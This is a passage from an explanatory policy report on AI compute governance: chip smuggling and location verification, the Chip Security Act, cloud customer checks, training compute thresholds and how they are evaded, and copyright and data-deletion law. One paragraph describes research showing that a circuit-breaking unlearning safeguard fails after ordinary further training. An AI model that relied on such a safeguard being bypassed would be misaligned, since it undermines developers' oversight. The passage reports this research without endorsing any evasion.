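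C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, searched public documents for individual transactions. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. Both sums are far smaller than the one in the Supermicro case. C4ADS points out that it could count only chips that a document mentioned by name, so its findings are good evidence that restricted chips still reach state-linked buyers but can't reliably show how many.

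Large-scale smuggling therefore seems close to certain, though the best estimate of its size could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Whatever the true figure, BIS is struggling to enforce the controls. It relies on tips, trade data, companies' own disclosures and visits to buyers' premises, and a chip may have passed through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before anyone visits. This has led to interest in location verification, which means checking where a chip physically is after it has been sold.

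### How a ping locates a chip

Satellite navigation is an obvious idea, but its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Most proposals use the internet instead. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method, which relies on "landmark" servers at known locations:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
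2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the answer back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that the answer came from a device holding that chip's key.
4. The operator converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Signals in optical fibre travel no faster than about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round-trip time between a server and a chip limits how far apart they can be. Because the signal covers the distance twice, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is about 100 times the round-trip time in milliseconds. If the round trip takes 20 milliseconds, for example, the chip is within about 2,000 kilometres of the server. The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay.

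Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server there gets an answer in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 500 kilometres, which rules out China. From Shenzhen, more than 2,500 kilometres away, the answer would take at least 25 milliseconds. (Radio signals travel about half as fast again as signals in fibre, so a cautious operator would allow 750 kilometres instead of 500, and China would still be out of range.)

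A chip's owner can delay its answer, making the chip look farther away than it is, but cannot make the signal arrive sooner than physics allows. A fast answer is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby. Either smuggling or a congested network could cause a slow answer, so it proves very little.

All of this assumes that the answer came from the right chip, and the only evidence of that is the chip's secret key. Someone who copied the key could leave another device in Kuala Lumpur to answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary who has the chip could potentially extract the key. They propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

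Even with a good key, the method is imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET's researchers put its accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two neighbouring data centres, and it can be too coarse near a border.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or working for an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would give the same result in both cases. The November 2026 rule is about who uses the chip, so location verification can help enforce the limits on shipping chips but does little for the limits on renting them.

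Most smuggled chips would probably stop responding rather than send a false location. A chip may also stop responding because its owner unplugged it, resold it or broke it, and some secure data centres have no internet connection. In practice, the system would produce one list of chips shown to be where they should be and another of chips that need follow-up. The second list is valuable to an agency that currently has to guess where to look, but only if the agency has enough staff to investigate.

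### Comparing the ways to check

*Tracking AI Chips* (CSET, 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares five families of methods for tracking chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, pings, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to.

They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. By their assessment, only physical inspections and pings currently meet all four criteria. The other methods all fail on security, and some also fail on verifiability or accuracy.

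To choose between the two remaining methods, pings and physical inspections, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections never found more chips per dollar than pings. This is partly because an inspector has to travel to every site, while a server can ping one more chip for almost nothing, so the advantage of pings grows with the number of chips. Inspectors are still necessary because a ping can't show what happened to a chip that has stopped responding. The researchers recommend pings for routine checks and a small number of inspections to investigate leads.

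They also recommend making one body responsible for knowing where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, because otherwise each seller can say that the chip is now someone else's responsibility. They recommend that an independent organisation certified by BIS operate the servers, since a chip designer has a commercial interest in not finding that its customers are smugglers.

CSET is fairly lukewarm about location verification. It expects the technique to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs at a "feasible but non-trivial" price, but thinks policymakers have paid too little attention to the shortcomings. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added cost could deter some smuggling but that nobody can know how much. The simulation can't estimate this deterrence because it counts chips found per dollar, not chips that smugglers decided not to smuggle.

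Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 processors. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that cloud firms outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use it. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain what happens to firms that refuse. The tool relies on signed reports from the chips, a feature Nvidia supports only on its two newest generations. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, which CSET advises against.

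### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location verification for the advanced chips that already need export licences. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a version in the House of Representatives.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment, up from 180 days in the 2025 bill, to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that goes to or moves within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

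The bill leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department. The department could accept pings, periodic inspections of the buyer's premises or, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), attestations from companies. This flexibility fits CSET's advice to let companies try different methods at first. But CSET would allow only methods that meet its four criteria, and company attestation is not one of the two that do. The Act's effect would therefore depend on which methods the department accepts.

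Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the bill calls the inspections "periodic", and that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move things before they arrive. Nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits for that reason. The quoted wording neither prevents the department from requiring such visits nor obliges it to.

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in December 2026. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report, the Act was one of three chip export measures in the bill, which still had to go through the House rules committee and then a final vote in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the measures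 within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Negotiators may have changed the Act's wording since March.

### Objections

Some critics think tracking would make the chips less secure. Modern AI chips have a sealed-off area that protects customers' data even from the company running the data centre. The chip's secret key is part of this area. In R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), Mark Dalton argues that connecting the area to a worldwide tracking network would give attackers a new way in. The landmark servers would be another target, because attackers could flood them with traffic or interfere with the timing of signals. CSET thinks the system would need between 39 and 500 of these servers.

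Supporters reply that the Act requires nothing sinister. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches and geofences, which disable a chip outside a permitted area. That overstates the clause it quotes, which says only that the Act may not be read as requiring these mechanisms. A manufacturer could still add one. The clause also doesn't address Dalton's complaint about accidental weaknesses. A better reply is that a ping carries only a random number and a signature, so the system doesn't need to see customers' data. Testing would have to establish whether engineers can build it without creating a security vulnerability, and owners of the most sensitive data centres could stay offline and accept inspections instead.

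According to Dalton's account of CSET's analysis, signing the answers in ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure option, while building the function into the hardware is the most secure but does nothing for chips already sold. CSET chose firmware, the low-level code that a manufacturer can update on an existing chip. Dalton calls this the least bad option, which may be true, but it is also the only one of the three that offers reasonable security for chips already in use.

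Industry groups have focused on cost and practicality. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." That position has become hard to defend. Researchers had already demonstrated the tracking technique on H100s by 2025, and Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia representatives had assured him privately, though never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

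The cost estimates vary but are all small. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts a software-only system at under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports a higher IAPS estimate for landmarks of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year. By comparison, the Supermicro indictment alone concerns $2.5 billion worth of servers. The estimates exclude the cost of investigators to follow up the leads, which may well be the larger expense.

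Chip companies also worry about losing customers who don't want American surveillance in their data centres. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) records that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over claims that the H20 contained location tracking and a remote shut-off. Nvidia denied that its chips had any kill switch. Congress had not yet passed anything, so the proposal alone may have been enough to cause trouble.

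IAPS makes the opposite argument, that if exporters could show where their chips were, governments would have less need for broad restrictions on whole countries, and companies could sell more. Such evidence might, for example, remove the need for the licences that BIS imposed on Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries in November 2026, although BIS has not promised to lift them in return. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that the company now considers some tracking commercially acceptable, or at least preferable to tracking rules written by Congress.

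The most far-reaching objection is that export controls push China to build its own supply chain. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's chips has to buy Chinese ones, and the money helps Huawei and its rivals improve. There are signs of this effort, though not necessarily of its success. Transformer reported in 2025 that China planned to triple its production of AI chips within a year. CSET found from 2025 data that Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment were steadily gaining market share in several kinds of tool.

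Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that controls on manufacturing equipment make it expensive for China to produce chips in the quantities frontier AI needs, and that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented. Epoch AI therefore expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years. The equipment controls are important to this argument because restricting chip sales alone would give Chinese manufacturers a protected market, and restricting equipment limits how quickly they can supply it.

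It is also unclear how much the controls are driving China's push for self-sufficiency. Beijing restricted the H20 after Washington had allowed it again, and it held back the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Since it turned away chips that China could legally buy, Beijing seems to have decided on self-sufficiency anyway, and looser American rules might not change its mind. But the controls may well have helped persuade it in the first place, and lifting them now wouldn't necessarily undo that.

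How long export controls work depends largely on how quickly Chinese firms can replace the parts of the supply chain that are hardest to make. Lithography is still one of the weakest segments of China's chip industry, according to CSET's equipment data, so controls on ASML's machines are likely to stay effective for longer than controls on Nvidia's chips.

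## Cloud computing and training thresholds

A developer that cannot buy advanced chips can often rent them from a cloud provider, which owns the hardware, bills the customer and can cut off access. Many proposals therefore ask cloud providers to watch for large or suspicious training runs. Most of these proposals need a number to separate large runs from ordinary ones, usually a training threshold.

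### What a cloud provider can see

Cloud providers collect a lot of information just to bill customers and keep their machines running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on providers' privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers to examine what a regulator could learn from these records.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it can show | Can the customer disguise it? |
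|---|---|---|---|
| Names, bank details, login locations | Yes | Who the customer is | Often, with false details |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the job looks like training or inference | Yes, but the job will probably run slower |
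| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | The same, in more detail | Yes, but the job will probably run slower |
| Code, training data, settings | No, by design | What the customer is actually building | Not applicable |

Chip-hours are the most useful of these records because they put an upper limit on the customer's computation. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. An H100 performs up to about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, which is common in training, so the customer can do at most about 7.8 × 10^25 operations at that precision. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so at a more typical 40 percent of full speed the total would be about 3.1 × 10^25. The provider can calculate both figures from the invoice, without looking at the customer's files.

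Power and network records help to show what kind of computing job was run. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular bursts of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Researchers have trained programs to recognise such patterns, and one program identified, with 95 percent accuracy, which of ten kinds of AI model was running. Heim and colleagues doubt that it would be as accurate in a real data centre, because the researchers generated most of the test jobs themselves under tidy conditions. Even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent company to the government.

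A cloud provider cannot tell what a model is for, because a training run that teaches it to design vaccines may look the same from outside as one that teaches it to design pathogens. The provider also cannot check whether the training data contained copied books or whether the developer ran a safety test it promised to run. With further development, the sealed-off areas on modern chips might let a customer prove one fact about a training run while keeping the rest secret.

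Heim and colleagues suggest asking large customers to declare what they are doing and comparing the declaration with the provider's records. They also want the duties to cover a company's use of its own data centres, so that firms like Google are not exempt.

### Know-your-customer rules

A know-your-customer rule requires sellers to identify their buyers and to report certain ones. Banks already do this to prevent money laundering. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) compares cloud providers to banks and to airlines, which must check their passenger lists. The organisation does not endorse the brief's recommendations as its own.

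The American effort began as a measure against hackers, Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. According to *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)* (Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues, 2021), the order directed the Commerce Department to make American providers of rented computing identify their foreign customers and keep records on them. Under President Biden's order of October 2023, providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models.

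The draft rule came out three months later, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required each provider to run a "customer identification program" for foreign customers. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order but left his own 2021 order in place, so the identification requirement kept its legal basis. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. A year later, Curl and Rozenshtein described the requirement as "in flux". A House bill drafted in January 2026 would order the Commerce Department to impose such checks, which suggests that it had not done so by then.

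Even if the rule had been finished, it would have had a large gap, because it covered only foreign customers. Heim and colleagues would extend it to American companies that rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. There are few such customers, so a provider could investigate each one closely, including who ultimately owns it. A less thorough check would probably miss a well-funded buyer using a front company.

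Export law is another way to regulate cloud computing. BIS has authority over the export, re-export and transfer of items, but a chip rented through the cloud stays where it is. BIS therefore did not treat cloud services as exports, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, would extend BIS's authority to "remote access".

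*Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, points out that the bill would not itself restrict anyone, because BIS would still have to decide which chips, countries and uses to cover. The Senate had not voted on the bill by the end of July 2026, and news reports did not list it among the three chip measures in that December's annual defence bill. BIS's November 2026 rule on overseas data centres affects some of the same customers by controlling sales of the chips they rent.

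### Renting compared with selling

A government that regrets a chip sale has few options, since the buyer has the chip and may use it for years, but a cloud provider can end a rental in minutes. Curl and Rozenshtein compare ending a rental to a bank freezing an account. They cite Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's argument that the United States should rent chips to China instead of selling them, because renting leaves American companies in control of the hardware.

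A cloud provider can stop a training run by closing the customer's account, but only while the run is under way. Once the customer has downloaded the finished model's weights, closing the account does not prevent them from using the model elsewhere. Large training runs take weeks or months, so there is time to act if someone is checking the records during the run.

Providers also can't block one particular model and leave the customer's other work running, because they can't see which model is which. They can only close the customer's whole account, which they do routinely for unpaid bills and abuse.

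Foreign customers also know that the US government could cut off their access to cloud computing. A bank or ministry may not want its computing to depend on US goodwill, and several governments are already paying for domestic data centres for roughly that reason.

### How a training threshold works

A training threshold is based on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, so a slow cluster can reach it by running for long enough. People often confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) confuse the two in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* when they describe the European Union's threshold.

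A standard formula gives a good estimate of the total. A model has N parameters, the adjustable numbers that become its weights, and it trains on D tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To make a prediction, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. The training compute C is therefore roughly

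C = 6ND

A model with 400 billion parameters, about the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model from 2024, might train on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute would be 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), which comes to 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The 10,000 H100s from the earlier example would need about 104 days to do this at 40 percent of full speed. (Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those N is the number in use.)

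This model would be over the line in Europe and under it in California and New York.

| Law | Threshold | Additional test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | None, but the provider can contest the result | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Heaviest duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million, under amendments agreed at signing | Signed December 2025, effective January 2027 |
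| Biden's executive order | 10^26 operations | None | Revoked January 2025 |

In the EU, a model above the training threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's law, the successor to the vetoed SB 1047, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

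The laws also differ in which computing counts toward their thresholds. California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers. The EU also includes the computing used to make artificial training data, which Biden's order left out. Two regulators could therefore calculate different totals for the same model.

### Checking a declared training run

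Regulators mostly learn a model's training compute from its developer. A dishonest developer could understate the compute used in a declared run or hide a run altogether. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's record of chip-hours is a decent check on both. That check is much less reliable if the developer owns the data centre, or if the provider's own government is complicit in the deception.

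Yonadav Shavit made the first full proposal for that harder case in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model from DeepMind. The scheme has four parts:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every large run, including the data, the code and intermediate copies of the weights.
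3. Inspectors examine a sample of chips, match the fingerprints to the declared runs, and repeat short stretches of training to confirm that the transcript is genuine.
4. Governments track chip sales so that nobody can assemble a large cluster the inspectors don't know about.

Inspectors would need to check only a sample of a company's chips. If 1 percent of the chips took part in a hidden run, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, assuming the fingerprints are reliable and the company can't swap chips before the visit.

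Researchers have since tested some of the parts. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud checked whether a training transcript was genuine by using a model's tendency to remember recent training data especially well. Their tests caught every attack that had defeated earlier methods. Repeating a stretch of training is difficult because different chips round numbers slightly differently and the discrepancies grow. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh got around this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), reproducing training exactly on three types of Nvidia processor. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, less than 1/3,000 of the number in the example model above.

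If a cloud provider cooperates, a regulator can already check roughly how much computing a customer has done. Researchers are still working out how to prove to a suspicious foreign government exactly what a frontier-scale training run computed.

### Legal limits

Any such check requires the government, or a company acting for it, to inspect private computers. Bernabei and colleagues cite the closest American precedent, a 2016 dispute in which the FBI demanded that Apple help it get into an iPhone belonging to a suspected terrorist in San Bernardino. Apple fought the demand, and the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court could rule. It is therefore unclear whether the government could compel a chipmaker or cloud company to build an inspection tool.

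One proposal is to collect very little, such as a snapshot of the weights or a yes-or-no answer on whether a training run crossed the threshold, and never the training data. This would help protect privacy but would not fully protect trade secrets, because a developer's weights are its most valuable property and usage records alone may reveal something about its training methods.

They were optimistic in May 2024 that the big laboratories would cooperate, because the laboratories had already signed voluntary safety commitments with the White House. The executive order they were writing about lasted another eight months. A new president can revoke a reporting duty created by executive order, which is one reason to prefer a statute.

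A government needs other governments to agree if its rules are to work beyond its border. France's AI Commission complained that Biden's order would reinforce American dominance by slowing AI development elsewhere. Supporters of an international inspectorate often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model, but its treaty came into force eleven years after the first American proposal in 1946.

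### Does compute track danger?

The case for thresholds assumes that more training compute makes a model more capable and that more capable models are more dangerous. The second assumption fails for some specialised models. Biden's order therefore set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Most of the recent criticism is about the first assumption.

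**Better algorithms.** *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, which is roughly a threefold fall each year. If the fall were exactly threefold, a developer could match the example model with 10^25 operations after about 14 months, and the new model would then fall below the European threshold with the same abilities.

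The true rate is uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that used the least training compute to reach each score on a capability index, and finds that this compute falls sixtyfold a year. At that rate, the same model would drop below the threshold in less than four months. In a comment on the paper, one reader called sixtyfold an overestimate but thought threefold was too low, because analyses of pretraining leave out distillation and post-training. At either rate, a threshold that stays the same for several years will miss models it was meant to cover.

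Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports on a 2025 paper arguing that most of the apparent algorithmic progress comes from a few methods whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If that is right, small developers gain much less from these methods than the headline rates of progress imply, and dangerous abilities will spread to modest clusters more slowly, which strengthens the case for thresholds.

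In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written in September 2025 with contributors from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Regulators typically count only the compute used to train the student, although most of the student's capability comes from the teacher's training. A law can cover distilled models explicitly. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million in compute.

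Thresholds also count every operation equally, however much it improves the model. OpenAI made o1 by giving an existing model extra training in working through problems step by step. Epoch AI's best guess is that the existing model was GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than 10 percent of the computing used in GPT-4o's pretraining, so it would have added little to the model's official compute total. With this training and more time to reason, the score on a set of PhD-level science questions rose from 48 to 77 percent.

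Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, shows a similar pattern over a longer period. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Total training compute also grew over this period, so reasoning methods may not be the only cause of the faster rise.

No training threshold counts the extra computing used at inference, when a model produces longer answers or tries a problem a hundred times and picks the best attempt. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 paper by Samar Ansari, suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that thinks for longer. The figures are illustrative, but even a tenfold gap would be enough to move a model across a legal threshold.

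Ansari lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models while they are in use and rates how ready each one is. Fifteen rely on technology that major companies already run commercially. But the ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates, and none of the twenty is adequate against a government that runs the model itself and wants to cheat. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement, although a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five.

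Know-your-customer checks are also harder to apply here. A provider can interview the few customers who rent 10,000 chips for three months, but not every customer whose software sends many small requests.

**Training in many places.** Until recently, a frontier model had to be trained in a single large data centre because the chips exchanged information constantly. Newer methods can cut this traffic up to 500-fold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company coordinates several of its own sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, volunteers or small firms pool their chips over the internet, ideally with nobody in charge.

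Distributed training still leaves the regulator with a company to hold responsible, but it makes cheating easier. A developer could split the example run equally among four cloud providers, each of which would see 9 × 10^24 operations and conclude that the job was below the European threshold. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank deposit to avoid a report. Providers might notice the traffic between the sites if they shared their records, but they mostly don't. The traffic can also be sparse. When contributors on several continents trained the model INTELLECT-1, their machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

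Decentralised training is the more radical threat, since there may be no one a regulator could order to stop, but so far it has been done on a much smaller scale. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and trained on about a trillion tokens, so by the 6ND formula it used 6 × 10^22 operations, around 170 times below the European threshold. It also performed worse than other models of its size. Kryś and colleagues stress that these methods change where the computing happens without reducing how much a developer needs, and they expect the largest companies to stay ahead.

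### Filters, updates and rules for companies

Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* presents the threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny, such as reporting and testing, rather than as a measure of danger. Some mistakes are acceptable in a first filter. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer loses some time and money on tests. Compute also has a practical advantage over test scores, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, when there is still time to prepare but no model to test.

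The argument for using a compute threshold as a filter is weaker for models below the threshold, because no one may ever examine them. The filter therefore needs to be paired with another way to select models for scrutiny, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

The other common reply is to update the thresholds regularly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, proposes a method for defining, measuring and revising the EU's threshold. The Commission can change that threshold without new legislation, and California's technology department has to review the state's definitions every year from 2027.

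A single compute threshold can't both track the most advanced models and keep covering a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A regulator who wants to watch the most advanced models should raise the threshold as the leading developers use more compute, or it will soon cover dozens of ordinary products. But if the concern is a fixed ability, the threshold should fall, because developers can achieve that ability with less compute each year. If the compute required falls threefold each year, a threshold that starts at 10^25 operations would have to drop to about 4 × 10^23 after three years, and it would then cover many more companies, most of them harmless.

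Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-based trigger would use a developer's annual research spending, which includes the teacher models, synthetic data, failed runs and reasoning experiments that compute totals miss or undercount. Accountants already know how to audit spending. A company also couldn't avoid the trigger by splitting a run among several cloud providers, because its total spending would include what it paid each of them.

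Under California's revenue test, a start-up that has raised billions of dollars and trained a frontier model but hasn't sold anything yet avoids the law's heaviest duties, though it still has some lighter ones. A test based on research spending would cover it fully. Neither test would cover a small team that spends a few thousand dollars adding a dangerous skill to someone else's downloadable model, and a training threshold usually wouldn't either.

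## Training data: disclosure, removal and proof

A model gets most of its abilities and tendencies from its training data, and legislators have three reasons to regulate that data. First, taking the data can itself be wrong, as when a developer copies a book or a photograph of someone's face without permission, even if the resulting model is harmless. Second, the data can give a model a bad trait, such as a bias against some job applicants. Third, it can give a model a dangerous ability, such as explaining how to make a virus more infectious. A rule that addresses one of these problems may do nothing about the others; paying authors, for example, doesn't make a model less biased.

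### Copyright and consent

American copyright cases about AI training depend mainly on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Judges consider, among other things, the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

The first appellate ruling on the question came on 29 September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The start-up ROSS Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions. They based the questions on thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short editorial summaries of points of law. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre v. Ross Intelligence*, called the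 dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that using the headnotes to build a direct competitor was not fair use.

The ruling may not help authors much against chatbot makers. ROSS's tool only returned passages from existing opinions, and the trial judge had stressed that "only non-generative AI is before me today", as the law firm Jenner & Block noted. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found, in separate cases against Meta and Anthropic, that training generative models on books was fair use. The judge in Meta's case also warned that such copying would often be illegal. The 13 authors who had sued Meta asked for permission to appeal, citing divergent rulings (Law360, *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*).

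In the copyright case against Anthropic, the judge held that training on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The company had to destroy the pirated files but not any models.

Privacy law protects people whose faces end up in a dataset. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get consent before it collects someone's face scan or fingerprint. Clearview AI scraped billions of photographs from sites such as Facebook to build a face-search tool that police forces use. People in its database sued under the laws of Illinois and several other states, and Curl and Rozenshtein put the settlement at $50 million. The money was to come from a 23 percent stake in Clearview's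 value, so their payout depends on how well the company does. A consent rule is effectively a ban for scrapers, because they can't ask billions of strangers for permission the way a photo app can ask its own customers.

Developers of language models likewise have difficulty negotiating with millions of authors. Curl and Rozenshtein describe one proposal, extended collective licensing, in which an organisation licenses a whole category of works to developers and distributes the fees, even to authors who never joined. Developers would no longer have to negotiate with each author, but someone would still have to decide what a forum post is worth compared with a novel.

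Images of child sexual abuse are a simpler legal matter because possessing them is already a crime, but careless scraping has still brought them into training sets. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images through LAION-5B, a public list of image links that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. A proposed class action against Elon Musk's company xAI alleges that it knowingly lets its chatbot Grok create such images and then trains Grok on them (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*).

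### Why deleting the data is not enough

Everalbum, a photo-storage company, used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition and misled them about it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made the company delete photographs and the face-recognition models it had built with them. The FTC imposed a similar order in 2022 over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data. Curl and Rozenshtein describe model deletion as a remedy for egregious misuse.

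The FTC had a good technical reason to target the models. Deleting a photograph from the company's disks does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. During training, each example shifts the weights slightly, and every later adjustment starts from those shifted values. By the end, one photograph has had a tiny effect on many weights, and nobody can find that effect and subtract it.

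The only sure remedy is to retrain the model without the photograph. For the 400-billion-parameter example model, that could take more than three months on 10,000 H100s. A developer might do this once after a court order, but not every time someone asks for their data to be removed.

Researchers have therefore tried to make models "unlearn" things through brief extra training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) review these methods and describe them as vulnerable to attack, prone to side effects and difficult to evaluate. They also tested one of the strongest, called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing when a forbidden topic comes up. The safeguard soon failed when they trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia text. That text was unrelated to the forbidden topic, so the knowledge had presumably been in the weights all along.

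Model deletion works better against a small company like Everalbum than it would against a frontier developer. Destroying a frontier model would waste a huge investment and cut off millions of users who had done nothing wrong, so a regulator might be reluctant to order it. Deletion would also be hard to confirm, because a model is a file and the company could keep a copy. If the developer had published the weights, other people would have copies too. Smaller models trained from the deleted one through distillation would remain unless the order covered them.

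### Disclosure laws

Authors can't claim payment or ask for deletion if they don't know who used their work. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary, providers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer. A newspaper might find its website on such a list, but a novelist whose book was in a pirated collection would have to infer that from the collection's name.

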